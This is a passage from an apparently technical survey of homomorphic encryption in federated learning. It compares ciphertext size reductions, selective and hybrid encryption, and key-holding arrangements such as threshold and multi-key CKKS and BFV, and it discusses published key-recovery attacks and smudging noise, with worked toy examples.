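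They trained classifiers for handwriting, celebrity photographs and tweets, with three clients. An 18-bit inner prime ruined the models. With 22 bits, accuracy fell by more than one percentage point in many settings. In longer runs, it began to decline after 25 rounds for handwriting and after 10 for tweets, possibly because errors built up over rounds. With 26 bits or more, accuracy matched that of unencrypted training. They recommend primes of 28, 26 and 28 bits, which total 82 bits, compared with NVIDIA's 140.

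For the handwriting model, which has 6.6 million weights, each client sent and received a total of 257 to 468 MB per round, depending on the primes. Without encryption, the total would have been about 53 MB.

How much a smaller scale saves depends on the software. Jin and colleagues varied the scale from 14 to 52 bits, but the update stayed at 103 MB, presumably because PALISADE stored every remainder in a full 64-bit word. They saw no loss of accuracy at 33 bits or more.

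A system that only adds can shrink its updates further. The earlier 55-bit modulus for 1,000 clients assumed a scale of $2^{40}$. If 26 bits of precision are enough for three clients, a scale of $2^{31}$ should be enough for a thousand, because their combined errors are roughly 30 times as large as one client's, which requires five more bits. The modulus would then be 46 bits and the expansion less than sixfold. Nobody appears to have tested this with a large number of clients.

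*Efficient Federated Learning with Low-Rank Updates under Homomorphic Encryption* (Ahmed, Alsharkawy and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Pack that uses a small modulus to reduce uploads by 63% in most rounds. The modulus is small enough to cause errors, so clients have to train an extra model to correct them, filter out weights for which the average differs too much from their own, and occasionally go back to full-sized ciphertexts.

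A smaller modulus does not reduce secrecy. Splitting the decryption key among several parties requires smudging noise, which is extra randomness that protects the key. This noise requires a larger modulus, which makes ciphertexts larger.

### Replacing half of each ciphertext with a seed

In the secret-key form of CKKS encryption, $(m + e - as,\ a)$, the second half, $a$, is a random polynomial that contains no information about the weights. The client can generate $a$ from a short random seed, typically 32 bytes, and send only the seed, which the aggregator uses to regenerate $a$. This halves the upload for the million-weight update, from 70 MB to 35 MB with the 140-bit modulus and from 30 MB to 15 MB with the 60-bit one. The download stays at full size because the sum of several clients' random polynomials does not come from any single seed.

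The ciphertexts remain semantically secure as long as the generator's output is indistinguishable from random and no seed is used twice. In the earlier single-number example, the secret key $s$ was 3 and client A encrypted 400 with $a = 4721$ and error 2, which gave 6239. If client B encrypted 100 with the same $a$ and error −1, it would send 5936. Subtracting the second ciphertext from the first gives 303, which reveals the difference between the messages, 300, almost exactly.

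Another drawback of this method is that every client needs a secret key, whereas public-key encryption lets a client encrypt without being able to decrypt.

### Packing quantised weights into Paillier ciphertexts

A Paillier ciphertext is a number modulo $n^2$, so it is twice as long as the public modulus $n$. With the 3,072-bit modulus recommended today, encrypting one 32-bit weight produces 6,144 bits, 192 times the original size. With a 2,048-bit modulus, the ciphertext is 128 times the original size. Ahmed and colleagues calculate that uploading the image classifier ResNet-18 at 2 MB per second takes 22 seconds unencrypted and nearly 45 minutes encrypted this way.

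Packing also reduces this expansion. A 32-bit value needs a 39-bit field, including seven spare bits for a sum over 100 clients. A 3,072-bit message holds 78 of these fields, so the expansion falls from 192 times to about 2.5 times. If the client first quantises its weights, rounding them to 8-bit integers, each field needs only 15 bits and 204 fit. The ciphertext then takes about 30 bits per weight, slightly less than the original 32-bit number. The client also performs one encryption for every 204 weights instead of one for each weight, which matters because Paillier is slow.

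BatchCrypt (2020) uses this approach for gradients. It clips extreme values, quantises all the gradients and encrypts them in batches. Secrecy is preserved because everything the client sends is still encrypted, but accuracy is reduced because clipping distorts the largest gradients and rounding distorts all of them.

Ahmed and colleagues object that BatchCrypt was built for FedSGD, in which clients send a gradient after every training step. In their own set-up, a client would need to send 78 gradients, each as large as the model, to match one round of federated averaging. Packing itself does not require such frequent updates, since clients can also pack quantised weights and send them once per round.

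### Sending fewer numbers

All of these methods still encrypt one number for every weight. A client adapting an existing model can avoid this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small additional matrices. For BERT, this reduced Jin and colleagues' message from 6.78 GB to 17 MB, a far greater saving than any change to the encryption. Clients can also share only part of the model. When Saengtong and colleagues' clients kept the last layer of the handwriting model to themselves, traffic fell to less than 4 MB, because that layer contained most of the weights.

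For models trained from scratch, Ahmed and colleagues propose HEAL-FL, which treats a layer's weights as an $m \times n$ matrix $W$. All clients share a basis matrix $V$, whose $r$ columns represent the most important directions in the weights. Each client encrypts and sends only the coefficients $C = WV$, which form an $m \times r$ matrix. The aggregator adds the clients' encrypted coefficients. The clients then decrypt the sum, divide it by the number of clients and multiply by the transpose of $V$ to approximate the average weights. This works with additive encryption because the sum of the clients' coefficients equals the coefficients of the summed weights.

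The basis has to change as the model changes, so every five rounds each client encrypts and sends $W^\top(WV)$. The aggregator adds these matrices, and the clients compute a new basis from the sum.

A large convolutional layer might have 512 rows and 4,608 columns, or 2.36 million weights. HEAL-FL sets $r$ to half the number of rows, here 256, so the client sends 131,072 coefficients per round and another 1.18 million numbers every fifth round. Over five rounds, this is 16% of what it would otherwise send. Across whole models, Ahmed and colleagues report reductions of 82% for ResNet-18 and 83% for the larger ResNet-34.

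Training time fell by much less, because the model needs more rounds with the approximation. With ten clients uploading at 2 MB per second, the saving was 5% to 31% with CKKS and 15% to 39% with Paillier. These figures assume that downloads take no time. Ahmed and colleagues say that accuracy did not fall, but their results show losses of 0.3 to 1.9 percentage points, with larger losses when clients had dissimilar data.

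HEAL-FL encrypts everything the clients send, so the aggregator learns no more than it would with full updates. The clients learn more than they would from ordinary averaging, because every five rounds they also decrypt a second sum, computed from the squares and products of one another's weights.

### Encrypting only the sensitive weights

Selective encryption encrypts only the weights that seem most revealing and leaves most of the update readable. In Jin and colleagues' tests, a 330 MB update from an image model grew to 5.35 GB with full encryption, 1.83 GB with 30% of the weights encrypted and 844 MB with 10%. NVIDIA offered a cruder version that encrypted only three layers of its spleen model. This cut the message from 283 MB to 43 MB and reduced the added training time to 5% or less.

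The schemes differ in how they choose what to encrypt. In FedML-HE, the sensitivity of a weight $w_m$ is

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left|\frac{\partial}{\partial y_k}\left(\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w_m}\right)\right|,$$

where $\ell$ is the loss, $K$ is the number of examples and $y_k$ is the correct output for example $k$. It measures how strongly the gradient for that weight responds to a change in the correct output. For a single linear neuron with loss $\frac{1}{2}(w \cdot x - y)^2$, the gradient for $w_m$ is $(w \cdot x - y)\,x_m$. Its derivative with respect to $y$ is $-x_m$, so the sensitivity is simply the average size of input $m$. Clients calculate these values on their own data and encrypt them, the aggregator adds them up, and all clients then encrypt the same top-ranked weights.

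*SenseCrypt* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2025) defines a weight's sensitivity as the change in the loss when that weight is set to zero, and approximates it as the absolute value of the weight times its gradient. Each client chooses which of its own weights to encrypt. It must stay within a budget that depends on its processor and connection, and keep an estimate of the information left exposed below a limit.

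FAS, the scheme in *A Selective Homomorphic Encryption Approach for Faster Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (Korkmaz and Rao, 2025), encrypts a fixed share of the weights without measuring their sensitivity. It adds random noise to the other weights and scrambles their bits with a key. Training was up to 90% faster than with full encryption, although for one model on chest X-rays the time fell only from 610 to 555 minutes. The aggregator has the key and unscrambles the weights before adding them, so the scrambling doesn't protect them from the aggregator.

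Each team tested its scheme by attacking the exposed weights:

| Scheme | Attack | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FedML-HE | Gradient matching on LeNet, a small image classifier | Encrypting the most sensitive 10% stopped it; with randomly chosen weights, protection began at 42.5% |
| FedML-HE | Text reconstruction from BERT | Encrypting the most sensitive 30% worked better than a random 75% |
| SenseCrypt | Recovery of the labels in a batch | With as little as 3.1% to 5.7% encrypted, the attacker's counts of examples per class were much less accurate than without encryption |
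| FAS | Image reconstruction | Similarity to the original images was 58% with 10% encrypted and 52% with 20% |

For general use, Jin and colleagues suggest encrypting the top 30% together with the first and last layers.

Korkmaz and Rao report that with FAS, similarity at 100% encryption was nearly the same as at 20%. An attacker who sees only ciphertexts learns nothing about the images, so 52% must be roughly the score for an uninformed guess. The 58% for FAS at 10% encryption therefore suggests that some information still leaked. Their reimplementation of FedML-HE did better, scoring 52% at 10% encryption.

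Even a perfect result in such tests would be much weaker than semantic security, which protects every property of the message against every feasible attack. Selective encryption fails the two-message game that defines semantic security, because an attacker can submit two updates that differ in an exposed weight and always tell which one was encrypted. The tests show only that particular attacks failed on particular models, and attacks improve. The cascading attack that recovered almost all of a batch of 64 photographs appeared three years after FedML-HE. An attacker may also want something other than a picture, such as whether the client typed a particular rare word. Averaged sensitivity scores can easily miss the weights for such a word, because those weights matter for so few examples.

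Jin and colleagues, as well as Korkmaz and Rao, also offer formal guarantees based on differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can change the probability of each possible output to a factor of at most $e^\epsilon$. A small $\epsilon$ therefore means strong privacy. Both analyses require noise on the unencrypted weights and add up $\epsilon$ over all of these weights. ResNet-50 has 25.6 million weights. If 10% are encrypted and each of the others has an $\epsilon$ of 0.001, the total is about 23,000, and a limit of $e^{23{,}000}$ is too large to guarantee any meaningful privacy. Jin and colleagues calculate that encrypting the most sensitive share $p$ multiplies the total by $(1-p)^2$ if sensitivities are spread evenly, so encrypting the top 10% reduces it by only 19%.

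The selection process can also leak information. SenseCrypt's clients send their sensitivity values to the aggregator once, at the start, so that it can group clients with similar data. Adding noise to these values is optional. Each value is roughly a weight times its gradient. If the clients calculate the values from the starting weights, which the aggregator has, it can divide each value by its weight to get the size of the gradient, though not its sign.

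*FedHENet* (Dopico-Castro, Fontenla-Romero and colleagues, 2026) has a similar problem. It trains only a final layer, in a single round, and encrypts one of the three matrices that each client sends. Encryption enlarges the message by a factor of just 2.25. Dopico-Castro and colleagues consider the other two matrices, $U$ and $S$, harmless. But these come from a decomposition of the client's data features, so the aggregator can compute $US^2U^\top$ and learn how the features correlate.

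### Letting the server produce the large ciphertexts

Hybrid homomorphic encryption keeps every weight encrypted and moves the expansion from the client to the server. The client encrypts its weights with a symmetric cipher, which uses the same key for encryption and decryption and hardly increases their size. It sends the server these encrypted weights and the key, which is encrypted homomorphically. The server then runs the cipher's decryption procedure with the encrypted key, which produces homomorphic ciphertexts of the weights.

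Correia, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Federated Learning*, built the first such system for federated learning that pairs the cipher PASTA with the exact lattice scheme BFV. PASTA turns a key into a stream of random-looking numbers and adds one of them to each weight, modulo 65,537. If an encoded weight is 9 and the stream number is 40,000, the client sends 40,009. The server uses the encrypted key to compute an encryption of 40,000, subtracts it from 40,009 and obtains an encryption of 9, without seeing the 40,000 or the 9.

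They tested the system on MNIST's handwritten digits, with a model of about 8,000 weights and 12 clients, four of which trained in each round.

| | BFV alone | PASTA with BFV |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after ten rounds | 98.0% | 97.6% |
| Client time per round | 17.9 s | 12.5 s |
| Upload per client | over 2,000 times larger | about 1.8 MB |
| Server time per round | 0.09 s | 5,804 s |

Accuracy without encryption was 98.9%. The client's time fell by 30%. Training takes 10.7 seconds either way, so nearly all of the saving came from encryption and decryption. But the server took 1,451 seconds to convert one client's update, about 15,621 times as long as the whole aggregation step with BFV alone. The server returns BFV ciphertexts in both systems, so the download did not shrink, and total traffic fell only by half.

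The 2,000-fold saving evidently owes more to poor packing in the BFV-only baseline than to the hybrid method. BFV has $N$ slots per ciphertext, twice as many as CKKS, so at the test's ring degree of 16,384, one ciphertext could have held all 8,000 weights. It would have been about the same size as the hybrid method's 1.8 MB upload, nearly all of which is the encrypted PASTA key. With a ring degree of 4,096 and a 60-bit modulus, the weights would fit into two ciphertexts totalling 0.12 MB.

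The hybrid method produces smaller updates for larger models, because PASTA needs about two bytes per weight and well-packed BFV needs about 15. Allowing for the encrypted key, the break-even point is around 140,000 weights. But the server's work grows in proportion to the model, and at the measured speed a million weights would take 50 hours per client per round. Correia and colleagues used a slow cloud processor and suggest running the work in parallel, which would help, but the server is still far too slow at this size.

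The method also limits precision and the number of clients. The weights must be rounded to 8 bits, and the weighted sum must stay below 65,537. With 63 training batches per client, four clients use almost the whole range, and a fifth would overflow it. Secrecy with this method depends on PASTA as well as BFV.

A more serious weakness is that all clients share one BFV key pair, although each has its own PASTA key. A client that intercepts another's message can decrypt the PASTA key inside it and then read the update. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning using Hybrid Homomorphic Encryption* (Costa, Correia and colleagues, 2026) offers two remedies. In the first, the client adds a secret mask to its PASTA key before encrypting it, and the server, which knows the mask, subtracts it from the ciphertext. In the second, the client encrypts the encrypted key again with the server's RSA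 key.

Masking adds almost no overhead, and accuracy was 98.35%. The RSA version increases the upload by 31% with a 3,072-bit key and adds 12 seconds of server time per client. Converting each update still takes about 1,400 seconds. Both remedies stop clients from reading each other's intercepted messages, but the clients still share the BFV key, so Costa and colleagues have to assume that no client colludes with the server. If one client gives the server that key, the server can decrypt every update it has received.

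## Who holds the decryption key

Someone has to decrypt the average, and the key that does so can usually also decrypt every update that went into it. So how well encryption hides updates from the aggregator depends on who holds the key and what they do with it.

### One key for every client

In the simplest arrangement, all clients share one private key, which the aggregator does not have. Morona-Mínguez and colleagues point out that this is safe only if every client has a private channel to the aggregator and no client colludes with it.

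In the earlier toy example of CKKS, the key was $s = 3$ and client A sent the ciphertext (6239, 4721). If client C intercepts it, C can compute 6239 + 3 × 4721 = 20,402, which leaves 402 modulo 10,000. That is A's value of 400 plus an error of 2. C could also give the key to the aggregator, which could then read every client's updates, including any it had stored from earlier rounds.

Ordinary connection encryption, such as TLS, prevents interception but not collusion, which becomes more likely as the number of clients grows. If each client independently has a 1% chance of being dishonest or hacked, the probability that the key leaks is about 10% with ten clients and 63% with a hundred. *Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning using Multiparty Homomorphic Encryption* (Hosseini, Chen and Khisti, 2025) criticises BatchCrypt, the system that packs quantised gradients, for assuming that no client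 colludes with the server.

The other arrangements take the complete key away from the clients. With $L$ clients, they compare as follows:

| Arrangement | Whom the aggregator can collude with and still not decrypt | Extra communication | Effect of a client dropping out |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared key | Nobody | None | None |
| Separate key authority | Any clients, but not the authority | One exchange with the authority per round | None |
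| Key split among all clients | Up to $L-1$ clients | Setup, then one exchange per round | Decryption fails |
| Key split so that any $t$ clients can decrypt | Up to $t-1$ clients | Setup with messages between all pairs of clients, then one exchange per round | None while $t$ clients remain |
| xMK-CKKS | Up to $L-1$ clients (its designers claim $L-2$) | Setup, then one exchange per round | Decryption fails |
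| A separate encryption key for each client | Up to $L-1$ clients | Setup between clients, then one decryption message per round | Decryption fails |

These limits assume that everyone follows the protocol, and they apply only to decryption. In any arrangement, $L-1$ clients who know the average can still find the last client's contribution by subtraction.

### A separate key authority

A key authority generates the keys, publishes the public key and decrypts averages for the clients. It has to keep the private key to itself, because giving it to the clients would recreate the shared-key arrangement.

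Largillier, Paygambar and colleagues (2026) report in *MOSAIC-FL, a micro-service based privacy-preserving framework with application to genomics* that most open-source platforms use single-key encryption and need either a trusted aggregator or a central authority to hold the key. They call this a single point of failure. If the authority colludes with the aggregator, the two can read everything, and if the authority goes offline, training stops.

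Even with an honest authority, a malicious aggregator could get one client's update decrypted by submitting it as the average, because the authority could not tell the two apart from the ciphertext.

### Splitting the key among all clients

Threshold homomorphic encryption replaces the authority with the clients themselves. Each client $i$ picks a secret polynomial $s_i$ and a small error $e_i$. Using a random polynomial $a$ that all of them know, it publishes $b_i = -as_i + e_i$. Adding these gives

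$$b = \sum_i b_i = -as + \sum_i e_i, \qquad s = \sum_i s_i.$$

The pair $(b, a)$ works as an ordinary CKKS public key, but nobody computes the matching private key $s$. To decrypt a ciphertext $(c_0, c_1)$, each client returns a partial decryption $d_i = c_1 s_i + e'_i$, where $e'_i$ is fresh noise. Adding these partial decryptions to $c_0$ gives $c_0 + c_1 s$ plus the noise, which is approximately the message.

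In the toy example, the clients might hold 5, −4 and 2, which sum to the same key, 3. The encrypted sum of A's and B's values was (1870, 2877). Without noise, the partial decryptions would be 4385, 8492 and 5754 modulo 10,000, and anyone could divide the first by 2877 to find A's secret, 5. With noise of 1, −2 and 2, the partial decryptions become 4386, 8490 and 5756. Adding them to 1870 gives 502 modulo 10,000, close to the true sum of 500.

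A partial decryption is one polynomial and a ciphertext is two, so each client uploads 50% more in every round. Anyone who collects $c_0$ and all the partial decryptions can read the average. If the aggregator must not see the average, the partial decryptions have to go to the clients instead.

### Decrypting when some clients are missing

When the key is split this way, one hospital's broken connection can block decryption for everyone. MOSAIC-FL avoids this with Shamir secret sharing, which hides a secret in a polynomial. For instance, the secret can be the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis. Any two points on the line determine that height, but one point alone gives no information about it.

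After generating its secret $s_i$, each client picks a random polynomial $S_i$ of degree $t-1$ with $S_i(0) = s_i$. It privately sends client $j$ the value $S_i(\alpha_j)$, where $\alpha_j$ is a public number assigned to $j$. Client $j$ adds up what it receives:

$$\tilde{s}_j = \sum_i S_i(\alpha_j).$$

These totals are points on the sum of all the polynomials, whose value at zero is $s$. Client $j$'s partial decryption is $d_j = c_1 \tilde{s}_j + e'_j$, and any group $T$ of $t$ clients can recover the message:

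$$m \approx c_0 + \sum_{j \in T} \lambda_j d_j, \qquad \lambda_j = \prod_{k \in T,\, k \neq j} \frac{\alpha_k}{\alpha_k - \alpha_j}.$$

For $t = 2$, suppose the toy clients choose lines with slopes 7, 20 and −11 and have the public numbers 1, 2 and 3. The lines add up to $3 + 16x$, so the clients hold 19, 35 and 51. If A and B decrypt, their coefficients are 2 and −1, and the key is 2 × 19 − 35 = 3. In practice, they apply the coefficients to partial decryptions and never reveal 19 or 35.

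Raising the threshold $t$ by one lets the system tolerate one more colluding client but one fewer missing client. With $L$ clients, it can tolerate $t-1$ colluders and $L-t$ dropouts. Ten hospitals with $t = 7$ could therefore tolerate six colluders and three dropouts.

Designers of this kind of scheme claim security against different amounts of collusion. Kanpak, Sav and Küpçü (2026), in *HE-OFT*, allow the server to collude with $t-1$ clients. Hosseini and colleagues count the server as one of the $t-1$ dishonest parties, so it can collude with only $t-2$ clients. Largillier and colleagues claim security only if no participants collude, although the secret sharing itself would withstand collusion among $t-1$ of them.

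Hosseini and colleagues also let clients who missed the setup contribute updates.

### Multi-key CKKS

In multi-key encryption, every client has its own key pair, and decrypting a sum requires all of the clients' private keys. An early version, MK-CKKS, let the server read individual updates when applied to federated learning. Each client computed its partial decryption from the second half of its own ciphertext. The server already had the first half and could add it to the partial decryption to recover that client's update.

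Ma, Naas and colleagues (2022) fixed this with xMK-CKKS in *Privacy-preserving federated learning based on multi-key homomorphic encryption*. The clients encrypt their updates under the sum of their public keys. Each client then computes its partial decryption from the summed ciphertext, so the partial decryptions no longer decrypt any individual update.

Although xMK-CKKS is called a multi-key scheme, its equations are the same as for a single key split among all devices. The server needs every device's help to decrypt, and Hosseini and colleagues note that aggregation fails if one device drops out and that adding a device requires new keys. The devices send their partial decryptions to the server, so the server sees the average. Ma and colleagues claim security against the server colluding with up to $L-2$ of the $L$ devices. They exclude $L-1$ because that many devices could subtract their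 own contributions from the aggregate and recover the last device's update, which they count as a breach.

They tested the scheme on ten Jetson Nano boards that learned to detect falls from accelerometer data. Accuracy was 94.28% with encryption and 94.47% without it. *Privacy-Enhanced Zero-Order Federated Learning via xMK-CKKS over Wireless Channels* (Ayli, Harris and colleagues, 2026) adapts the scheme to devices that transmit simultaneously over radio, each sending one encrypted number per round.

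Splitting the key does not stop a malicious aggregator from submitting one client's ciphertext for decryption as the average. Kanpak and colleagues prove that an honest server is necessary whenever clients decrypt ciphertexts the server sends them.

### How a decrypted average can reveal the key

With CKKS, a key holder who decrypts honestly can still expose the secret key $s$ by sharing the result. Decryption computes $d = c_0 + c_1 s$, which is the message plus the encryption noise. Anyone who has the ciphertext and the full-precision result can subtract $c_0$ and solve for $s$.

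In the toy example, the summed ciphertext (1870, 2877) decrypts to 501. An aggregator that learns this result can solve $2877s \equiv 501 - 1870 \equiv 8631 \pmod{10{,}000}$ to get $s = 3$. Real polynomials give $N$ linear equations in $N$ unknown coefficients, which a computer can solve quickly. The errors would normally make such equations hard to solve, but the decrypted result includes them exactly. Li and Micciancio published this attack in 2021 and showed that it worked on most mainstream CKKS libraries.

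Clients that share a key gain nothing from the attack because they already have the key. But if they send the aggregator the decrypted average at full precision, the aggregator may be able to recover the key and decrypt their individual updates. Rounding the average first would make the attack's equations inexact, but that alone does not prove the system secure.

Semantic security does not cover this risk, so Li and Micciancio proposed a stronger notion, IND-CPA-D, where the D stands for decryption. Checri, Sirdey and colleagues define it in *On the practical CPAD security of “exact” and threshold FHE schemes* by extending the two-message game for semantic security. The attacker can submit many pairs of messages, and the challenger encrypts either the first message of every pair or the second message of every pair. The attacker can also request any permitted computation on these ciphertexts,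 and can have a ciphertext decrypted if the result should be the same whichever messages the challenger encrypted.

These decryptions should be useless, because the attacker can already calculate the answers. With CKKS they are useful because they also contain noise.

The noise can reveal information about a message even without revealing the key. In *Low communication threshold fully homomorphic encryption*, Passelègue and Stehlé give the example of encrypting either (10, 10) or (0, 0) and subtracting the second number from the first. The result is 0 in both cases, but the noise is larger for (10, 10).

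### Attacks on exact and threshold schemes

In 2024, Checri and colleagues deliberately made BFV decryption fail and so showed that the scheme is vulnerable to these attacks. Cryptographers had long assumed that it was safe because it rounds away its noise during decryption.

Their attack starts with an encryption of 0 and adds the ciphertext to itself repeatedly, which multiplies its error. In a simple scheme that encrypts single bits modulo $q$, the result changes from 0 to 1 when the multiplied error reaches $q/4$. With $q = 10{,}000$ this limit is 2,500. If 833 copies still decrypt to 0 and 834 decrypt to 1, the original error must be 3 or −3, because 833 × 3 is 2,499 and 834 × 3 is 2,502. The attacker repeats this for many ciphertexts and adds pairs of them to find out which errors have the same sign. The attacker can then solve linear equations for the key.

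The attack took under three minutes and fewer than a million decryptions against BFV in Microsoft's SEAL library with a ring degree of 4,096. It took up to 75 minutes against OpenFHE. HElib resisted the attack because it estimates the noise in each ciphertext and does not decrypt if the estimate is too high.

For an exact scheme with a single key, a larger modulus combined with such a check is a remedy with fairly low overhead. Checri and colleagues calculate that, for computations one multiplication deep, OpenFHE's modulus would have to grow from 120 to 131 bits, making multiplication 9% slower.

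Threshold schemes are more exposed because clients regularly see decrypted results without holding the full key. Any client can encrypt messages of its choice with the joint public key. If it can also get the group to decrypt sums of those messages, it has the same capabilities as the attacker in the IND-CPA-D game. Bendoukha, Sirdey and colleagues (2025) presented a concrete key-recovery attack based on this game in *Unveiling the insecurity of threshold FHE based federated learning*.

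The noise that clients add to their partial decryptions can prevent this only if it is large enough. The Lattigo library's default minimum was a standard deviation of 3.2, about the same as an ordinary encryption error. Checri and colleagues found that even a standard deviation of $2^{30}$ was too small. Some ciphertexts have an error of exactly 0 in a given coefficient, and these still decrypt correctly however often the attacker doubles them. The attacker can pick them out and use them to build its equations. The attack then needs about 50 times as many ciphertexts, but it remains practical.

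xMK-CKKS has the same weakness. Ma and colleagues draw the noise in each partial decryption from the ordinary error distribution, also with a standard deviation of 3.2. This hides a device's secret in a single message but does not hide the noise in the ciphertext. MK-CKKS had used larger noise, which Ma and colleagues removed as part of simplifying decryption, two years before Checri and colleagues published their attack.

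### What smudging noise costs

Smudging noise must be large enough that the ciphertext's own noise makes no detectable difference to the total. For 128-bit protection, the smudging noise usually has a standard deviation $2^{64}$ times that of the ciphertext noise, so the modulus needs at least 64 more bits.

In a system that only averages, the noise in threshold CKKS roughly doubles the size of an update. Morona-Mínguez and colleagues calculated parameters for 32 clients and 20 bits of precision. Threshold CKKS needed a scale of 118 bits, almost all of it to lift the message above the noise, and a modulus of 120 bits. This modulus exceeds the 109-bit limit for a ring degree of 4,096, so the degree had to rise to 8,192. Generating such large random numbers also takes time, because they do not fit into a computer's usual 64-bit words.

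Checri and colleagues conclude that smudging makes CKKS much less attractive for threshold encryption, because the large noise it adds can reduce the precision of the result. Morona-Mínguez, Pedrouzo-Ulloa and Pérez-González (2024) disagree in *A Critical Look into Threshold Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation*. They point out that BFV also needs a larger modulus, and find that threshold CKKS and BFV ciphertexts are similar in size when used to average updates.

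### Is IND-CPA-D too strict for averaging?

The IND-CPA-D definition lets the attacker choose the computations, but an aggregator in federated learning is supposed to do only one. Alexandru, Al Badawi, Micciancio (who co-wrote the original definition) and Polyakov argued in 2024 that it forces designers to use impractically large parameters, because the noise has to protect every computation the scheme permits. They proposed an "application-aware" version that covers only the intended computation. Morona-Mínguez and colleagues adopt this relaxed version for averaging and assume the clients and the aggregator follow their instructions exactly.

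On that assumption, the attack on BFV fails. The attack adds a ciphertext to itself until it no longer decrypts correctly. An honest aggregator includes each update in the average only once, or a modest number of times if it applies whole-number weights. A designer can easily choose a modulus that prevents decryption errors in such a sum.

The relaxed definition helps CKKS less, because an attacker can solve for the key from an honestly computed average. A system that reveals full-precision results therefore still needs protection. Choosing parameters for averaging alone does not remove most of the overhead of smudging either. The 120-bit modulus above already assumes that the aggregator only adds 32 ciphertexts, and the smudging factor of $2^{64}$ accounts for more than half of its bits.

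The disagreement therefore depends on whether the aggregator can be trusted to compute the average. If hospitals trust the server they hire to follow the protocol but don't trust it with their data, the relaxed definition is reasonable. If the server might submit other ciphertexts for decryption, the relaxed definition no longer applies, and the strict one would not be enough either, because the server could have a client's update decrypted.

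### New keys every round, or fewer decryptions

Another problem with schemes that let any $t$ clients decrypt is that the coefficients $\lambda_j$ can amplify the noise. If A and C decrypt in the toy example, their coefficients are 3/2 and −1/2. Dividing by 2 modulo a large prime means multiplying by a number about half as large as the prime, which would make small noise enormous. Many schemes therefore fix the decrypting group in advance, so that each member can multiply its key share by its coefficient before adding noise.

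Colin de Verdière, Passelègue and Stehlé (2026), in *On Threshold Fully Homomorphic Encryption with Synchronized Decryptors*, showed that an attacker can efficiently recover the secret key in the main schemes of this kind. As Largillier and colleagues describe the attack, the attacker combines partial decryptions made for different groups to cancel the smudging noise, then reconstructs shares of the key using the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. Colin de Verdière and colleagues propose fixing this by masking each partial decryption with pseudorandom values, so that the decryptions reveal nothing unless they come from exactly the designated group.

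MOSAIC-FL uses one of the vulnerable schemes, but adds smudging noise to counter the attack by Checri and colleagues. It also generates new keys every round so that an attacker cannot combine partial decryptions from different rounds. The paper describes the added overhead as negligible compared with training and communication. However, Hosseini and colleagues found that repeating the setup every round had more overhead than their own scheme, which sets up the keys once.

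New keys also weaken the main advantage of a threshold, which is tolerance of dropouts. Every client that contributes to the key has to be online at the start of each round, so the system tolerates dropouts only after that. If a member of the decrypting group drops out partway through, a replacement group may have to decrypt the same average under the same key, which is the situation the attack exploits. Fixing one group for all rounds, which MOSAIC-FL also allows, avoids this but makes every member of that group indispensable.

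HE-OFT reduces what gets decrypted. It adapts a public pretrained model to the clients' shared task in a single round. Each client trains its own copy and uploads only the encrypted change to the final layer. The server combines these changes, and nobody ever decrypts them. To classify an example, a client runs the public part of the model locally and sends the encrypted output to the server. The server applies the final layer and finds the highest-scoring label, all under encryption. The other clients then help convert the encrypted label so that only the client that asked can read it.

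The client receives only the label because it could use the scores to work out the final layer. For a layer with n inputs, n + 1 answers would be enough. Each client also has a limited number of queries, which limits how many decryptions an attacker can observe under one key.

HE-OFT reached 61% to 79% accuracy on five tasks, compared with 20% to 48% for a client training alone. This was 85% to 96% of the accuracy of a model that the clients could read. But each query took 7 to 29 minutes on one processor core, or about one to four minutes when a GPU did part of the work. The tested version also required every client to take part in decryption, so a single dropout would have prevented it.

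### Cancelling the noise instead of hiding it

Morona-Mínguez and colleagues (September 2026) avoid large smudging noise by removing the ciphertext noise before anyone sees the result. They can do this because a client that encrypts with its own secret key knows exactly which error it added. A client using a joint public key would not know this, because that key contains other clients' errors.

During setup, each client $i$ picks a secret key $s_i$, and the clients jointly generate random masks $r_i$ that add up to zero. In each round, all clients use the same random polynomial $a$. Client $i$ encrypts its encoded update $m_i$ under the key $s_i + r_i$ and sends

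$$b_i = -a(s_i + r_i) + e_i + m_i.$$

When the aggregator adds these, the masks cancel. Each client then releases a partial decryption containing a small fresh error $\tilde{e}_i$:

$$h_i = a s_i - e_i + \tilde{e}_i.$$

Adding all the $h_i$ to the aggregator's sum removes the keys and the original errors, leaving $\sum_i m_i + \sum_i \tilde{e}_i$. The remaining noise is unrelated to the ciphertexts, so it can be small.

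Suppose clients A and B have the values 400 and 100, errors 2 and −1, and $a = 4721$, again modulo 10,000. Their secret keys are 5 and −2, and their masks are 1234 and −1234. A sends 1083 and B sends 5255, which add up to 6338. With fresh errors of 1 and −2, their partial decryptions are 3604 and 557. Adding these to 6338 gives 10,499, or 499 modulo 10,000, which is the sum of the two values, 500, plus the fresh noise of −1.

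The masks prevent anyone from applying a partial decryption to a single update. Adding A's two messages gives 4687, which reveals nothing useful. Without the mask, A would have sent 6797, and adding 3604 would have given 401. Clients can safely share $a$ because their keys differ, but they must never reuse it with the same keys.

The method also makes ciphertexts much smaller. Everyone knows $a$, so clients send one polynomial instead of two, and the modulus does not need room for smudging noise. Since averaging needs only addition, Morona-Mínguez and colleagues also put one weight in each of the $N$ coefficients, instead of using $N/2$ slots. They compared the method with a key split among all clients, for 32 clients and a model of 16.4 million weights, using one thread of a server processor:

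| | Split key, BFV | Split key, CKKS | Separate keys, BFV | Separate keys, CKKS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 20 bits | 20 bits | 21 bits | 30 bits |
| Ring degree | 8,192 | 8,192 | 2,048 | 2,048 |
| Modulus | 120 bits | 120 bits | 42 bits | 42 bits |
| Encryption, per client | 6.45 s | 12.61 s | 2.56 s | 2.53 s |
| Aggregation | 2.44 s | 3.13 s | 1.42 s | 1.43 s |
| Decryption, per client | 28.76 s | 37.29 s | 2.13 s | 2.34 s |
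| Total | 37.65 s | 53.03 s | 6.12 s | 6.35 s |

With these parameters, an encrypted update would be about 492 MB with the split key and 86 MB with separate keys, compared with 66 MB for unencrypted 32-bit weights. Encryption with separate keys therefore makes the update only about 1.3 times as large, although each client must also send a partial decryption of the same size. Morona-Mínguez and colleagues calculate that, across a range of precisions, split-key ciphertexts are between 3.3 and 16 times as large as separate-key ones, with the biggest difference at low precision.

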